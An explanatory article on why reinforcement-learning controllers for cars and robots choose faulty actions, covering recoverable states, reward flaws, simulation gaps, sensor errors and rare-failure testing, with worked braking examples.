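# Faulty actions by controllers trained with deep reinforcement learning, and how they can be corrected at run time

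## How a learned controller works and what makes an action faulty

Deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network to make a series of decisions by trial and reward. Engineers use it to build controllers for physical systems such as robot arms, cars and aircraft. Many times a second, the network takes in sensor readings and outputs a command, such as a motor torque or a braking force. Such a controller can issue thousands of sound commands and then one that sends the machine towards a collision. In run-time correction, a separate component checks each command before the machine carries it out and replaces it if it looks dangerous, leaving the network unchanged. The component must be able to tell faulty commands from sound ones early, because the command that makes a crash unavoidable often comes well before the crash.

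### Training by trial and reward

Training consists of a very large number of attempts. At each step, the network proposes an action, the system moves, and the training software returns a number called the reward, which the designers have defined to reflect what they want. For a car, the reward might be a small positive number for every metre of progress and a large negative number for a collision. At first the actions are close to random. After each batch of attempts, an algorithm adjusts the network's internal weights so that actions followed by a high total reward become more likely and those followed by a low total become less likely. Because the total covers the whole attempt, the network can learn to brake seconds before a collision would otherwise occur.

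The finished network is called the policy, or π, and maps each observation to an action. *MORTAR* (Wang, Zhou et al., 2024), a work on correcting such controllers at run time, contrasts this with conventional control design, in which an engineer has to work from the equations that govern the machine. Reinforcement learning needs only the trials. However, *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec et al., 2026) stresses that a high reward in the trials gives no formal guarantee about the resulting controller.

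Most of the trials take place in simulation, where a crash does no damage, but some controllers learn on physical robots. *What Matters for Simulation to Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (2026) traces this practice back to the 1990s, when the tasks were simple and the choices few, and credits a later algorithm, Soft Actor-Critic, with bringing deep networks to real hardware. Simulation can also supply complete information about the simulated world. In *DexFormer 2.0* (2026), a project on grasping with robot hands, the policy in simulation received the exact state of the object. No sensor on the real robot could measure that, so the researchers trained a second policy to use two depth cameras and the joint positions, and ran it on the robot without further training. It grasped and delivered the object in 23 of 25 trials with one hand and 17 of 25 with another. The researchers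 had excluded the combination of the second hand and that robot arm from the original policy's training.

### The closed loop

After training, engineers usually freeze the policy and let it run. The state s is the true condition of the system, such as the positions and speeds of all relevant objects, and the observation o is what the sensors measure of it. The policy outputs an action a = π(o), the laws of motion take the system to its next state f(s, a), and the cycle repeats. This cycle is called the closed loop, and the sequence of states it produces, s₀, s₁, s₂, …, is a trajectory. Many papers, including the one by Wang and colleagues, write a = π(s) for short, which is harmless as long as the sensors are right.

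The policy issues actions at a fixed rate, and the machine carries out each one until the next arrives. In *Supply Geometry, Learn Execution* (2026), a study of two robot arms, the policy needed 9 ms on a laptop processor to compute an action, and the arms required a new one every 50 ms. The policy succeeded in 21 of 24 trials, and in two of those successes the arm missed the object at first and then recovered. A closed loop makes such recovery possible because the missed grasp shows up in the next observation, and the next action can correct for it. The same feedback can also compound an error, since a bad action leaves the system in a worse state from which the policy must choose its next action.

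### Scoring a trajectory against a specification

A reward is a poor way to state what a machine must never do, because it adds everything up, and enough progress can outweigh an occasional minor collision. Engineers therefore write the requirement separately as a specification, a precise statement of what the system must do or avoid over time. A common language for specifications is signal temporal logic, which combines comparisons of measured quantities with a few words for time. *Structural-Ambiguity-Aware Translation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) explains that "always" means a condition holds at every moment of an interval, "eventually" means it holds at some moment in the interval, and "until" means one condition holds up to the time when another does.

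Take the requirement that the distance d to the nearest obstacle always stays above 2 m during half a second. In the notation of the logic, with G (for "globally") standing for "always", this reads

G[0, 0.5] (d > 2).

Suppose the distances at six successive control steps are 6.0, 4.5, 3.1, 2.4, 2.9 and 3.8 m. Subtracting 2 from each gives the margins 4.0, 2.5, 1.1, 0.4, 0.9 and 1.8. *Scenario MPC with STL Specifications and Pareto-Based Feasibility Repair* (2026) gives the rules for turning such margins into a robustness score. For "always", the score is the lowest margin in the interval, which here is 0.4. The score is positive if the trajectory satisfies the specification and negative if it violates it, and it is further from zero the more clearly the trajectory does either. If the fourth distance had been 1.7 m, the score would have been −0.3, even though the other five margins are positive.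 For "eventually", the score is the highest margin, because the condition has to hold at only one step.

*Temporal-Logical Stochastic Processes* (2026) treats a score of exactly zero as a boundary case, where the sign alone does not settle whether the requirement is met. In the example, a car that comes to exactly 2.0 m scores zero under both "above 2 m" and "at least 2 m", but it violates the first and satisfies the second.

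The score is for a whole trajectory, so an engineer can see from it that something went wrong and by how much, but not which action was responsible.

### A car that brakes too late

A car travels at 20 m/s (72 km/h) in a straight line towards a stopped obstacle. It can brake at up to 5 m/s² but cannot swerve, and its policy chooses an action every 0.1 s. The state consists of the gap d and the speed v. For now, the specification is only that the car must not hit the obstacle.

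A car that starts at speed v and brakes at a constant rate b has a squared speed of v² − 2bx after x metres. It stops when this reaches zero, so its stopping distance is v²/(2b), which here is 400/10, or 40 m.

Now suppose the gap is 30 m and the car is still doing 20 m/s. Even if the car brakes fully now, its squared speed after 30 m is 400 − 300 = 100, so it hits the obstacle at 10 m/s. No choice the policy can make will prevent the collision. The choice that mattered came five control steps earlier. At 20 m/s the car covers 10 m in half a second, so the gap was then 40 m, and full braking would just have been enough.

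| Time after the 40 m gap | Gap when full braking begins | Speed at impact |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 40 m | 0 (stops at the obstacle) |
| 0.1 s | 38 m | 4.5 m/s |
| 0.2 s | 36 m | 6.3 m/s |
| 0.3 s | 34 m | 7.7 m/s |
| 0.4 s | 32 m | 8.9 m/s |
| 0.5 s | 30 m | 10.0 m/s |

Braking one control step too late turns a stop into an impact at 4.5 m/s. If the car brakes only at 30 m, the impact comes two seconds later, twenty-five control steps after the action that made it unavoidable.

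### Recoverable and unrecoverable states

The example illustrates three kinds of state. A state is unsafe if it already violates the specification, as when the car has hit the obstacle. It is unrecoverable if it does not yet violate the specification but no sequence of available actions can prevent a violation, as with the 30 m gap at 20 m/s. It is recoverable if some sequence of available actions still keeps the system safe, which for the car means that d is at least v²/(2b). *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (Derajić, 2026) derives the same boundary for a robot approaching a wall.

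Several fields have their own terms for this idea. Roboticists use "inevitable collision state", which *Inevitable collision states* defines as a state from which a collision eventually occurs whatever trajectory the robot follows. Control theorists call the set of all recoverable states the viability kernel or the maximal safe set, and researchers who verify software call the set of all other states the losing set. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives a more extreme example than the one above, a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. It also describes an aircraft flying in formation that still has the required 30 m of separation but is closing too fast to turn, climb or descend out of the way.

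The boundary depends on the car's stopping distance, which grows with the square of its speed. At 10 m/s the car needs 10 m to stop, at 20 m/s it needs 40 m, and at 40 m/s it needs 160 m. The textbook section *The region of inevitable collision* shows the same quadratic growth. An alarm set at a fixed distance, such as 30 m, would sound needlessly early for a slow car and too late for a fast one. The boundary also depends on the specification. If the car must keep a clearance of 2 m, it needs a gap of 42 m at 20 m/s, and it reaches that point one control step sooner.

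### The definition of a faulty action

Recoverability is a property of states, but a monitor has to judge actions. *A Learnable Safety Measure* (Heim, von Rohr and colleagues, 2019) connects the two by defining a state-action pair as viable if the next state, f(s, a), is recoverable. Its example is a toy spaceship that hovers above the ground, with three thruster settings and gravity that grows stronger near the surface. At the second-lowest height above the ground, exactly one setting saves the ship, and at the lowest none does, even though the ship is still flying.

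An action is faulty if it leads to a violation of the specification or takes the system out of the recoverable states, even though a safe action was available.

A car travelling at 20 m/s, 41 m from the obstacle, is in a recoverable state. If the policy holds its speed for one control step, the gap shrinks to 39 m while the stopping distance remains 40 m, so holding speed is faulty. Any braking from about 2.5 m/s² up to full braking during that step is acceptable, because the car can still stop if it brakes fully afterwards. At 42 m even holding speed is acceptable, while at 40 m only full braking is. Heim and colleagues use the size of this range of acceptable actions as a measure of safety, because the controller must be more precise when fewer actions are acceptable.

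The last clause of the definition, that a safe action was available, excludes accidents that nothing could have prevented. Researchers who test learned policies have arrived at the same condition. In *Debugging a Policy*, Steinmetz, Fišer and colleagues (2022) count a situation as a bug only if some alternative policy does better in it. *Discovering Avoidable Planner Failures of Autonomous Vehicles using Counterfactual Analysis* (2020) applies this idea to self-driving software by replaying a failure with a cautious substitute policy in control. If the substitute avoids a crash, the failure was avoidable, but a crash by the substitute doesn't show that the failure was unavoidable, because a better policy might have prevented it.

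Under this clause, only the action at the 40 m gap in the table above is faulty. The next four actions each hold speed and make the impact harder, but they do not count as faulty because no safe action was left. One could widen the definition to cover actions that make an unavoidable violation worse. It seems better to keep it narrow, because the narrow version identifies the moment when intervention could have prevented the crash. The definition can then be paired with a requirement that a correcting component keep reducing harm after a violation becomes unavoidable.

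In practice, too, that moment can come many steps before a collision. Kresse and colleagues searched backwards from predicted collisions to find where a learned cruise controller needed changing. With their larger set of starting situations, they had to search through sequences of eleven or more control steps, so blocking only the actions that lead directly to a collision would have come too late.

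Wang and colleagues use a different definition. They call an action unsafe if the trajectory that follows it under the existing policy is likely to end in a negative robustness score. If a policy never brakes for this obstacle, holding speed is already unsafe by their criterion at a gap of 80 m, because the policy will go on to crash. By the recoverability criterion, the same action is sound, because something else still has almost two seconds to take over and brake. The policy-based criterion gives an earlier warning and can draw on recordings of how the policy behaves. However, it marks harmless actions as unsafe because of what the policy will do later, so a component that relies on it may intervene unnecessarily. Recoverability depends on the best the machine could do, which is easy to work out for a car on a straight road but very hard for most robots. Derajić reports that one such computation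 takes seconds to minutes, even for robots with only a few state variables. Recoverability is therefore best treated as a standard for monitors to approximate.

### Four hard cases

A sound action can still end in a crash if an unforeseeable disturbance follows it. Suppose the gap is 60 m and the policy holds its speed for one more step, but the next stretch of road is covered in spilled diesel, which halves the available braking. The stopping distance is now 80 m and the car crashes. Judging the action in hindsight, when we know the state was already unrecoverable, would be wrong, because with a bad enough surprise any action can end in a crash. Derajić instead fixes in advance a set of disturbances that the system has to withstand, and calls a state safe only if the controller can keep it safe against every one of them. If diesel on the road is outside the set, the action was not faulty.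 Whether an action counts as faulty therefore depends heavily on the choice of set. If the set is too small, the label "recoverable" means little on a real road. If it contains every imaginable disturbance, no state is recoverable, so no safe action is ever available and, by the definition, no action is ever faulty.

Some researchers settle for a weaker guarantee. *Provably Safe Navigation for Mobile Robots with Limited Field-of-Views in Dynamic Environments* notes that no robot with a limited view can rule out every collision, and guarantees only that the robot will be standing still if one happens. Others use probabilities. In *Viability of Future Actions* (2025), a state is viable if the controller can avoid failure with probability one. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rejects a state if failure within a limited time is unavoidable with high probability. This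 allows for rare events but requires someone to choose the probability threshold.

The opposite case is a reckless action that happens to end well. The car holds its speed at a gap of 40 m, and a second later the obstacle, a stopped lorry, drives off. There is no collision, and the robustness score is positive. The action was still faulty if the lorry staying put was one of the possibilities the car had to withstand, as it surely should be. Similarly, for software, *About Instruction Sequence Testing* (2012) separates a fault, a defect in a program, from a failure, a visible departure from the required behaviour, and calls an error "masked" when no failure follows it. Tests that check only outcomes miss such cases. They can also miss actual violations. A robot can break a safety rule and still complete its task, so *EAST* (2026), a method for testing robots in simulation, records safety separately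 from success.

An action can also satisfy a badly written specification. Suppose the engineers require a distance above 2 m, as before, but only for the next two seconds. Starting from the 40 m gap, the car holds its speed for half a second and then brakes fully. After two seconds the gap is still 5.6 m, so the trajectory scores +3.6. Half a second later the car hits the obstacle at 10 m/s. No action was faulty under that specification, and the mistake was made by the people who chose the interval. Hobbs and colleagues describe this gap in common engineering terms. Verification checks whether a system meets its requirements, validation checks whether it meets its users' needs, and a system can pass verification but fail validation. Such mistakes are easy to make in everyday language. In "always keep 2 m away and slow down before the junction", it is unclear whether "always" also applies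 to slowing down. A monitor built from a mistaken specification will approve the same actions that the specification allows, so run-time correction doesn't protect against this kind of mistake.

The remaining case is an action that is right for the observation but wrong for the state. Suppose the true gap is 41 m, but the sensor reports 50 m. The policy holds its speed, as a good policy should at 50 m, and the car enters an unrecoverable state. The action is still faulty, because the definition refers to the state and braking was available. Now suppose a policy receives the correct reading of 41 m and holds its speed anyway, perhaps because training rarely put it in that situation. The action and the crash are the same, but the fault now lies in the policy rather than in its input. Where the fault lies can also depend on what the designers knew. If they knew that the sensor could be wrong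 by 10 m, they should have wanted a policy that brakes at a reported 50 m, so holding speed at that reading is a fault in the policy too.

Wang and colleagues name insufficient training and noise from the environment as the origins of faulty actions, but the two need different remedies. A monitor that compares the action with the reading will stop a car that holds its speed at a reported 41 m. Given the false reading of 50 m, the same monitor will let the action through unless it has some other way of estimating where the car is.

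## What training can leave unlearned

Wang and colleagues name "insufficient training" as one of two origins of faulty actions. The phrase covers at least six different shortfalls, and longer training does not help with several of them. The policy may have had too few training steps or encountered too few dangerous states. Its designers may have chosen the wrong scenarios, or a reward that does not express the specification. The simulator may differ from the real system, and the network may generalise badly between the states it has visited.

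### Too few steps and too few dangers

If training stops too early, the algorithm has not yet adjusted the policy's weights enough to make good actions likely. The right remedy is more of the same training. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes a driving policy trained by self-play in a simulator called Gigaflow, meaning that one policy controlled all the cars and learned from their encounters with one another. In one test, an obstruction forced several lanes to merge into one. After 100 million training steps, the cars left their lanes and crashed. After a billion, they avoided collisions, but only those on the right got through. After 10 billion, cars in the left lane sometimes merged, and after 100 billion, every car got through reliably.

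Policies do not improve steadily during training. In *DreamTest*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) reran starting situations from the training logs of three policies, using the finished versions. A simulated car that steers by camera succeeded on 227 tracks where it had failed during training, but failed on 291 where it had succeeded. A parking policy did better, with 71 failures fixed and 20 new ones. Some of these reversals are due to chance, since the same start can end differently on two runs, but they are still a reason not to assume that a policy keeps every skill it learns.

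A competent policy also stays out of danger, so it gets little practice at escaping it. Suppose the car in the running example has learned to start braking at a gap of 60 m. It will then almost never be 41 m from the obstacle at 20 m/s, so training provides almost no evidence about what to do there. If something unusual puts the car in that state, the policy's action is little better than a guess. In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026), a policy trained to imitate recorded driving ran into the back of a slowing car for much the same reason, as the recordings contained too few of the moments just before a stop. A policy trained by self-play slowed down and steered around the other car.

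More training helps here, but slowly. A situation that arises once in 100,000 episodes (complete attempts) comes up about three times in 300,000, and less often as the policy improves. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues found that ordinary traffic came to dominate their data, and that these uneventful steps barely changed the weights. They therefore discarded up to 80% of the samples and kept those in which an action had turned out clearly better or worse than expected. Many algorithms discard each batch of experience after using it. Hsu, Huang and Ha (2021), in *Improving Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning using Unsupervised Action Planning*, therefore kept a separate store of actions that had brought a simulated robot out of danger, and reused the best of them when a similar danger arose. When they added the store to one standard method, total failures during training fell in five of six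 tasks and stayed the same in the sixth, though the failure rate in one navigation task still exceeded 40%.

### Missing scenarios and misleading rewards

If a scenario never occurs in training, more of the same training won't supply it. For example, a car trained only at speeds up to 20 m/s has never needed more than 40 m to stop, so its training includes no example of the 90 m it needs at 30 m/s.

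Naik, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reinforcement Learning for Space Robotics*, measured the effect on a four-legged robot in a hall that imitates the surface of the Moon. A policy trained only on flat, unvarying simulated ground walked well on level ground. When it tried to cross the side of a slope, the robot fell in nine out of ten trials, within a couple of seconds of starting the climb. A policy that had also trained on slopes of up to 20 degrees either got across or stopped partway.

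Training on a skewed choice of scenarios can also be useful. In a driving experiment in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) trained their policy on tracks with sharper bends than the test tracks, and this cut its failures roughly 20-fold.

A reward that does not express the specification is harder to repair, because successful training then optimises the wrong objective. Suppose a car earns 1 point for arriving early and loses 100 for a collision. A risky manoeuvre that gains the point but causes a collision once in 200 attempts loses only half a point on average to collisions. It therefore raises the expected reward, and longer training will make the policy choose it more consistently.

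*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) describes driving policies trained on a map of Tartu, Estonia, with a penalty for crossing the stop line at a red light. The line covered only the lane entering the junction, so the policy sometimes steered into the oncoming lane and drove round it. The researchers watched 110 red-light violations in another simulator and attributed about 16% to this manoeuvre. They attributed the rest to a rule in the second simulator that also penalised cars that had crossed the line before the light turned red but had not yet driven fully into the junction. The policy also had no reward for stopping at stop signs, and it usually stopped only if another vehicle was coming. In 14% of the 117 stop-sign violations the researchers watched, it failed to stop and created a dangerous situation.

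The walking robot that stopped on the slope may be a milder example. Naik and colleagues suggest it had learned to stand still because falling carried a penalty.

### When the simulator differs from the machine

Suppose the simulated brakes slow a car at 5 m/s² but the real ones at only 4 m/s². If the policy has learned to brake fully at a gap of 42 m, the car stops in simulation with 2 m to spare. On the road, it needs 50 m to stop and hits the obstacle at 8 m/s. More training in the same simulator could make this worse, because a reward for progress encourages the policy to brake ever closer to the simulated limit.

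Roboticists call the mismatch between simulation and reality the reality gap, and *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) surveys its sources and the attempts to close it. The gap often shows up only on the hardware. In *HuMBLE* (2026), a humanoid robot's policy had learned to keep the ankles stiff. This caused no trouble in simulation, but the real robot stumbled frequently when a foot landed at an unusual angle. Motors are another common source of trouble. *Isaac Sim-to-Real* (2026) reports great difficulty transferring a walking policy to a four-legged robot until the simulator included a learned model of the robot's motors.

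The standard remedy is domain randomisation. The software draws new physical properties for the simulated robot and its world in each training run, and the policy has to cope with all of them. *Remember Where You Walk* (2026), a project on legged robots exploring mazes, randomised body mass, foot size, joint friction, gravity, ground friction, motor strength, delays, sensor noise and sudden pushes.

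Naik and colleagues tested the effect of varying ground friction during training. They trained two policies with the same variations in the robot's body, but varied friction between 0.6 and 1.0 for one and fixed it at 1.0 for the other. On a wet vinyl sheet, the robot fell in three of ten trials with the fixed-friction policy and in none of ten with the other. On carpet, the two policies were hard to tell apart. Sisask and colleagues needed randomisation even to transfer policies between two simulators. During training, they multiplied every steering and acceleration command by a hidden factor between 0.9 and 1.1. Without this variation, their policies steered too much or too little in the second simulator and made no meaningful progress.

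Randomisation makes a policy more cautious. If the brakes might deliver between 4 and 6 m/s² and the policy cannot tell which, it has to start braking 50 m ahead, even in a car that could stop in 33 m. Randomisation also covers only the properties that someone has thought to vary. *HuMBLE* added rough terrain to the training after the robot had stumbled, because until then there was no reason to suspect a problem with the ankles.

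### Gaps between visited states

No policy visits every state during training, so the network has to generalise from the states it was trained on. This usually works. A policy that brakes correctly at gaps of 40 m and 44 m will probably do so at 42 m. But training doesn't guarantee this, and when the state has many variables, the unvisited regions are vast.

Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026), in *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, mapped where trained policies fail. They used eight algorithms to train policies on three simple control problems, such as balancing a pole on a cart, and tested each policy from up to 100,000 starting situations. Many failures formed solid blocks, often in the hardest part of the range, and the blocks tended to appear in similar places across algorithms. Other failures were isolated points surrounded by successes. Difficulty explains the blocks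 fairly well. The isolated points are what one would expect if the network generalises unevenly, although the maps alone are not proof. They also fit an earlier finding, cited by Lin and colleagues, that a policy can succeed at a hard version of a task and fail at an easier one.

More training of the same kind fills some of these gaps but cannot fill them all. In the same study, 47 numbers describe the humanoid robot's starting pose. Trying every combination of just two values for each number would take 2⁴⁷ episodes, or about 140 trillion.

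### The arithmetic of rare failures

Whatever their cause, the failures that remain after long training are hard to see. If a policy fails with probability p in each episode, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent episodes is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn).

For a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, the probability of seeing none has to fall to 0.05. This happens when pn = ln 20, or about 3, so the tester needs about 3/p episodes. Conversely, after n episodes without a failure, the tester can say with 95% confidence only that p is below about 3/n.

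In 2018, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind trained five policies to keep a simulated humanoid on its feet, each for just under 300,000 episodes. Each episode began from a different standing pose, taken from another policy's successful runs to make sure that the robot could recover from it. After training, the median policy failed about once in 110,000 episodes. By the formula, a tester would need 330,000 episodes, more than the whole training run, for a 95% chance of seeing a fall. With 110,000 episodes, there would still be a 37% chance of seeing none. Even failures this rare matter in use, because a thousand such robots, each doing a hundred episodes a day, would together fall about once a day.

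The researchers used failures during training to predict where the finished policy would fail. During training, a policy passes through weaker versions that fail far more often, and they assumed that these versions fail in situations similar to those where the finished policy fails. For each training episode, they recorded the starting situation, how far training had got, how much random variation the software was adding to the actions, and whether the episode ended in failure. They discarded the earliest episodes, when the policy could fail from almost any start, and trained a second network on the remaining records to predict the probability of failure from a given start. To test the finished policy, they drew 10,000 random poses, or 1,000 random tracks in the driving task, and ran the policy only on the one with the highest predicted risk. They repeated this until the policy failed.

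| Task | Random testing | With the failure predictor | Median gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 episodes | 5 episodes | 198-fold |
| Humanoid | 110,000 episodes | 33 episodes | 3,100-fold |

*Median number of episodes needed to find one failure, over five policies per task. The gain is the median of the five individual gains.*

On the humanoid, this shortened the search from about three days to six minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor. The predictor only had to rank the starting situations in roughly the right order, so its estimates of how often the finished policy fails could be inaccurate.

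The same ranking can also help estimate the failure rate. The tester runs risky starts more often than they naturally occur, then gives each failure a correspondingly smaller weight so that the oversampling doesn't inflate the estimate. On the humanoid task, getting within a factor of three of the true rate with 95% confidence took 15,000 episodes with this method and 510,000 without it.

The researchers also compared 50 versions of a humanoid policy, saved at regular intervals during training. Reliability went up and down, and the last version was not the best. Random testing gave no basis for choosing among 36 of the 50, because those 36 never failed during the evaluation.

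Failures from early in training can help find those that remain in the trained controller, but only if weaker and stronger versions of it fail in similar situations. Vardhan and Sztipanovits (2022), in *Rare event failure test case generation in Learning-Enabled-Controllers*, tested this assumption on a car that had to brake for an obstacle 100 m ahead. In the harder of their two scenarios, a patch of road had a different grip. Random testing of a policy trained for 15,000 episodes took an average of 22,252 episodes to find a failure there, while a predictor trained on earlier failures took 36. But the predictor's quality varied considerably between training runs, which they attributed to the uneven progress of training, which can make old failures a poor guide to new ones. A model of where earlier failures had clustered needed only 4 episodes in this scenario but almost 4,000 in the simpler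 one, so neither method was dependable alone. Using both took 5 episodes in the harder scenario and 3 in the simpler one. Some of the crashes may not count as faults, because the starting speeds came from a bell curve with no upper limit, and at the highest speeds no braking would stop a car within 100 m.

### What recent searches have found

Researchers who look hard enough still find failures in policies trained with current methods. Lin and colleagues trained one policy for each of four tasks and ran each from 100,000 random starts. The pole-balancing policy failed 226 times, a lunar lander 164 times, a humanoid 112 times, and a car that has to build up speed to climb a hill 56 times. They checked that even the hardest starts were solvable, so the failures came from the policies. However, they retrained until each policy had at least one failure and fewer than 500. The figures therefore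 show that good policies can fail, but can't be used to estimate how many do.

Their own search method needs no record of training. It starts with the situations that look hardest from the task description, such as a pole that is already tilting fast, and spreads the remaining tests evenly. On average, it found a first failure after 63 tests for the pole, compared with 492 for random testing, and after 525 for the humanoid, compared with 1,261.

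Like Uesato and colleagues, Xu and colleagues used training logs, but they trained a network to predict how an episode unfolds step by step, rather than to predict failure directly from the starting situation. They used the network to play out each candidate start, then ran the 50 most suspicious starts in the real simulator. On average, this exposed 14.5 new failures of a parking policy, 21.5 of a humanoid and 12.2 of the camera-steered car. Random testing found fewer than one each for parking and driving, and at most four for the humanoid. In *The Pursuit of Diversity*, Bartlett, Liem and Panichella (2025) searched for failures that were different from one another as well as likely. They found up to 83% more unique failures in a driving policy than an earlier tool had.

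Failure rates vary widely across these studies. When Xu and colleagues reran the logged starts, the finished policies failed in 1.4% of the parking episodes, 6.6% of the humanoid ones and 12.8% of the driving ones. The humanoid of Lin and colleagues failed in only 0.11%. The policies and tasks differed, and so did the tests, since Xu and colleagues varied the starting pose over a range three times as wide. Tests also differed within one study. At a failure rate of 12.8%, fifty random driving tests should have produced about six failures instead of fewer than one, so the randomly drawn tracks were presumably easier than those in the log. A policy's failure rate therefore depends on the tests used, and it can change a great deal when the machine goes somewhere new.

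### How far scale and randomisation go

Gigaflow is the best reason to think that these gaps will close by themselves. Its largest policies drove 1.6 billion km in training, or 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on a single eight-processor machine. In a long test in the same simulator, the policy averaged three million km, or 17.5 years of continuous driving, between incidents. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) gives a rate for human drivers of one police-reported crash per 800,000 km in the United States and, by a different count, one crash per 24,800 km in San Francisco. It also describes the learned drivers of the time as far worse than people. If simulated kilometres were equivalent to real ones, Gigaflow's policy would be better than human drivers.

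The policy also did well in simulators it had not been trained in. In 44,097 short scenes based on recorded traffic, it had 187 collisions. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues reviewed all of them and judged only five to be avoidable and the policy's fault. In most of the others, another car swerved into the car it was driving or the scene began with a collision already under way.

The recorded scenes lasted only 8 to 14 seconds each, so together they add up to between 100 and 170 hours of driving. Five avoidable collisions in that time is one every 20 to 34 hours. The comparison with 17.5 years is not quite fair, because the recorded scenes may be harder than average driving and erratic behaviour by other cars contributed to some of the five collisions. Even so, a difference of several thousandfold suggests that much of the policy's reliability depends on the conditions it trained in, where every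 other driver was a copy of itself.

The results are also hard to reproduce on a smaller scale. Sisask and colleagues used the same general approach with networks a tenth of the size and 57 or 630 years of simulated driving. On a standard set of test routes, their policies scored about 30 out of 100, compared with 93 for Gigaflow. More compute would probably narrow that difference but would not by itself correct the red-light reward. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) adds a small amount of recorded human driving to self-play and reports collisions in fewer than 1.5% of test scenarios, which is a good rate for a simulated driver but far too high for a real car.

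Randomising the training conditions also leaves some failures. In *VLK* (2026), which trains humanoids to act on camera images, varying the lighting and camera position during training raised walking success under changed conditions from 41% to 90%, but about one attempt in ten still failed. *Fail2Progress* (2025) suggests that broad randomisation alone is an inefficient way to cover the situations a robot has not learned to handle. Its robot, which plans with learned models of its own skills instead of using a single policy, succeeded in 48% of trials after training on broadly randomised scenes and in 86% after training on scenes built around its earlier failures. Naik and colleagues recorded no falls in ten trials on wet vinyl, but that result is compatible with a true fall rate as high as 26%.

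Scale and randomisation work well against problems caused by too few training steps, rare dangers and foreseeable differences between simulator and machine, but do much less about a mistaken reward or a condition that nobody thought to include. Faults therefore persist, though in the best policies they are now rare and in unknown places. At one incident per 17.5 years of driving, a fleet of 10,000 cars on the road day and night would still have more than one a day. Engineers also cannot assume that a real car would do as well as the simulated one. To show with 95% confidence that it averages at least three million km between incidents, they would have to drive it about nine million km without one.

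## How sensor noise and disturbances lead to wrong actions

A policy can choose a faulty action even in a situation that training covered well. Its observation may be wrong, so it responds to a state the machine is not in, or an outside disturbance such as a gust of wind may change the effect of its action. Small errors and disturbances are constant in real machines, and most are harmless. Whether one causes harm depends largely on how long it lasts and whether the closed loop damps or amplifies its effect.

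### Types of error and disturbance

Suppose the car is travelling at 20 m/s, and its policy is to brake fully once the measured gap to the obstacle falls to 42 m, and then keep braking. With a correct sensor, a level road and good brakes, the car stops 2 m short of the obstacle.

| Type | What it changes | Example | True gap when braking starts | Speed at impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | Observation | Each reading has a fresh error, typically about 1 m | At least 40 m in 99% of approaches | Usually none |
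| Constant bias | Observation | Every reading is 3 m too long | 39 m | 3.2 m/s |
| Delay | Observation | Every reading is 0.2 s old | 38 m | 4.5 m/s |
| Missing data | Observation | The sensor misses the readings at 42, 40 and 38 m | 36 m | 6.3 m/s |
| Disturbance | System | A downhill slope cuts the deceleration to 4.5 m/s² | 42 m | 4.7 m/s |
| Actuator error | System | The brakes deliver 90% of the commanded deceleration | 42 m | 4.7 m/s |

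Random noise makes some distance readings too long and others too short. If the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 m, the car brakes too late only if the readings at 44 m and 42 m both come out above 42 m and the reading at 40 m is more than 2 m too long. The chance of all three is about 1%.

A constant bias never cancels out in this way. If the sensor always reads 3 m too long, the true gap is 39 m when the reading reaches 42 m. The squared speed at the obstacle is then 400 − 2 × 5 × 39 = 10, so the car hits it at about 3.2 m/s on every approach. A delay acts like a bias that grows with speed, because in 0.2 s the car travels 4 m at 20 m/s but only 2 m at 10 m/s. A delay has the same effect if the reading is fresh but the command reaches the brakes late. Missing data also cause a delay if the software repeats the last good reading.

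In the last two rows of the table, the readings are correct but the car responds differently. At a deceleration of 4.5 m/s², the car needs 44.4 m to stop, so braking at 42 m is too late. The faulty action was holding speed at 46 m, provided that the car was required to handle such a slope or such weak brakes.

*RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents a software library for training policies and testing them under altered conditions. The library redraws noise at every step but holds a bias for a whole episode. It treats delay as a separate category because delay can affect readings, commands or the control rate.

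Often an engineer knows only the largest error a sensor can make. A worst-case analysis then assumes the most harmful error within that bound at every step. This covers noise, bias and deliberate interference, as long as none exceeds the bound. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (Zongo and Wei, 2026) uses such a bound for small delivery drones that find their position by satellite, then tests ways to correct for the error in flight. Reflections from buildings can shift these positions by tens of metres, so the paper allows an error of up to 60 m in each coordinate, multiplied by a severity between 0 and 1. At a severity of 0.5, two drones that appear 160 m apart on a straight east–west route may really be 100 m apart, the paper's threshold for a near collision.

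### From a wrong reading to a wrong action

An error δ changes the policy's action from π(s) to π(s + δ). If the action is continuous, such as a braking force, the size of the change depends on how steeply the policy's output varies with its input. Let L be the steepest slope anywhere. Then

|π(s + δ) − π(s)| ≤ L · |δ|.

The Lipschitz constant is the smallest L that satisfies this. Suppose that at 20 m/s a policy increases braking linearly from zero at a distance reading of 50 m to 5 m/s² at 42 m. The slope is 0.625 m/s² per metre, so a 3 m error in the reading changes the braking by at most 1.9 m/s². If the whole increase took place between 43 m and 42 m, the slope would be 5 m/s² per metre, and the same error could turn full braking into none.

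No such limit applies to a policy that chooses between separate actions, such as "brake" and "hold speed". A small error doesn't change the action for most readings, but at a decision boundary even the smallest error can. The car's 42 m rule creates such a boundary. If the sensor reads 42.1 m when the true gap is 42.0 m, the car holds its speed for another step and uses up its entire 2 m of clearance.

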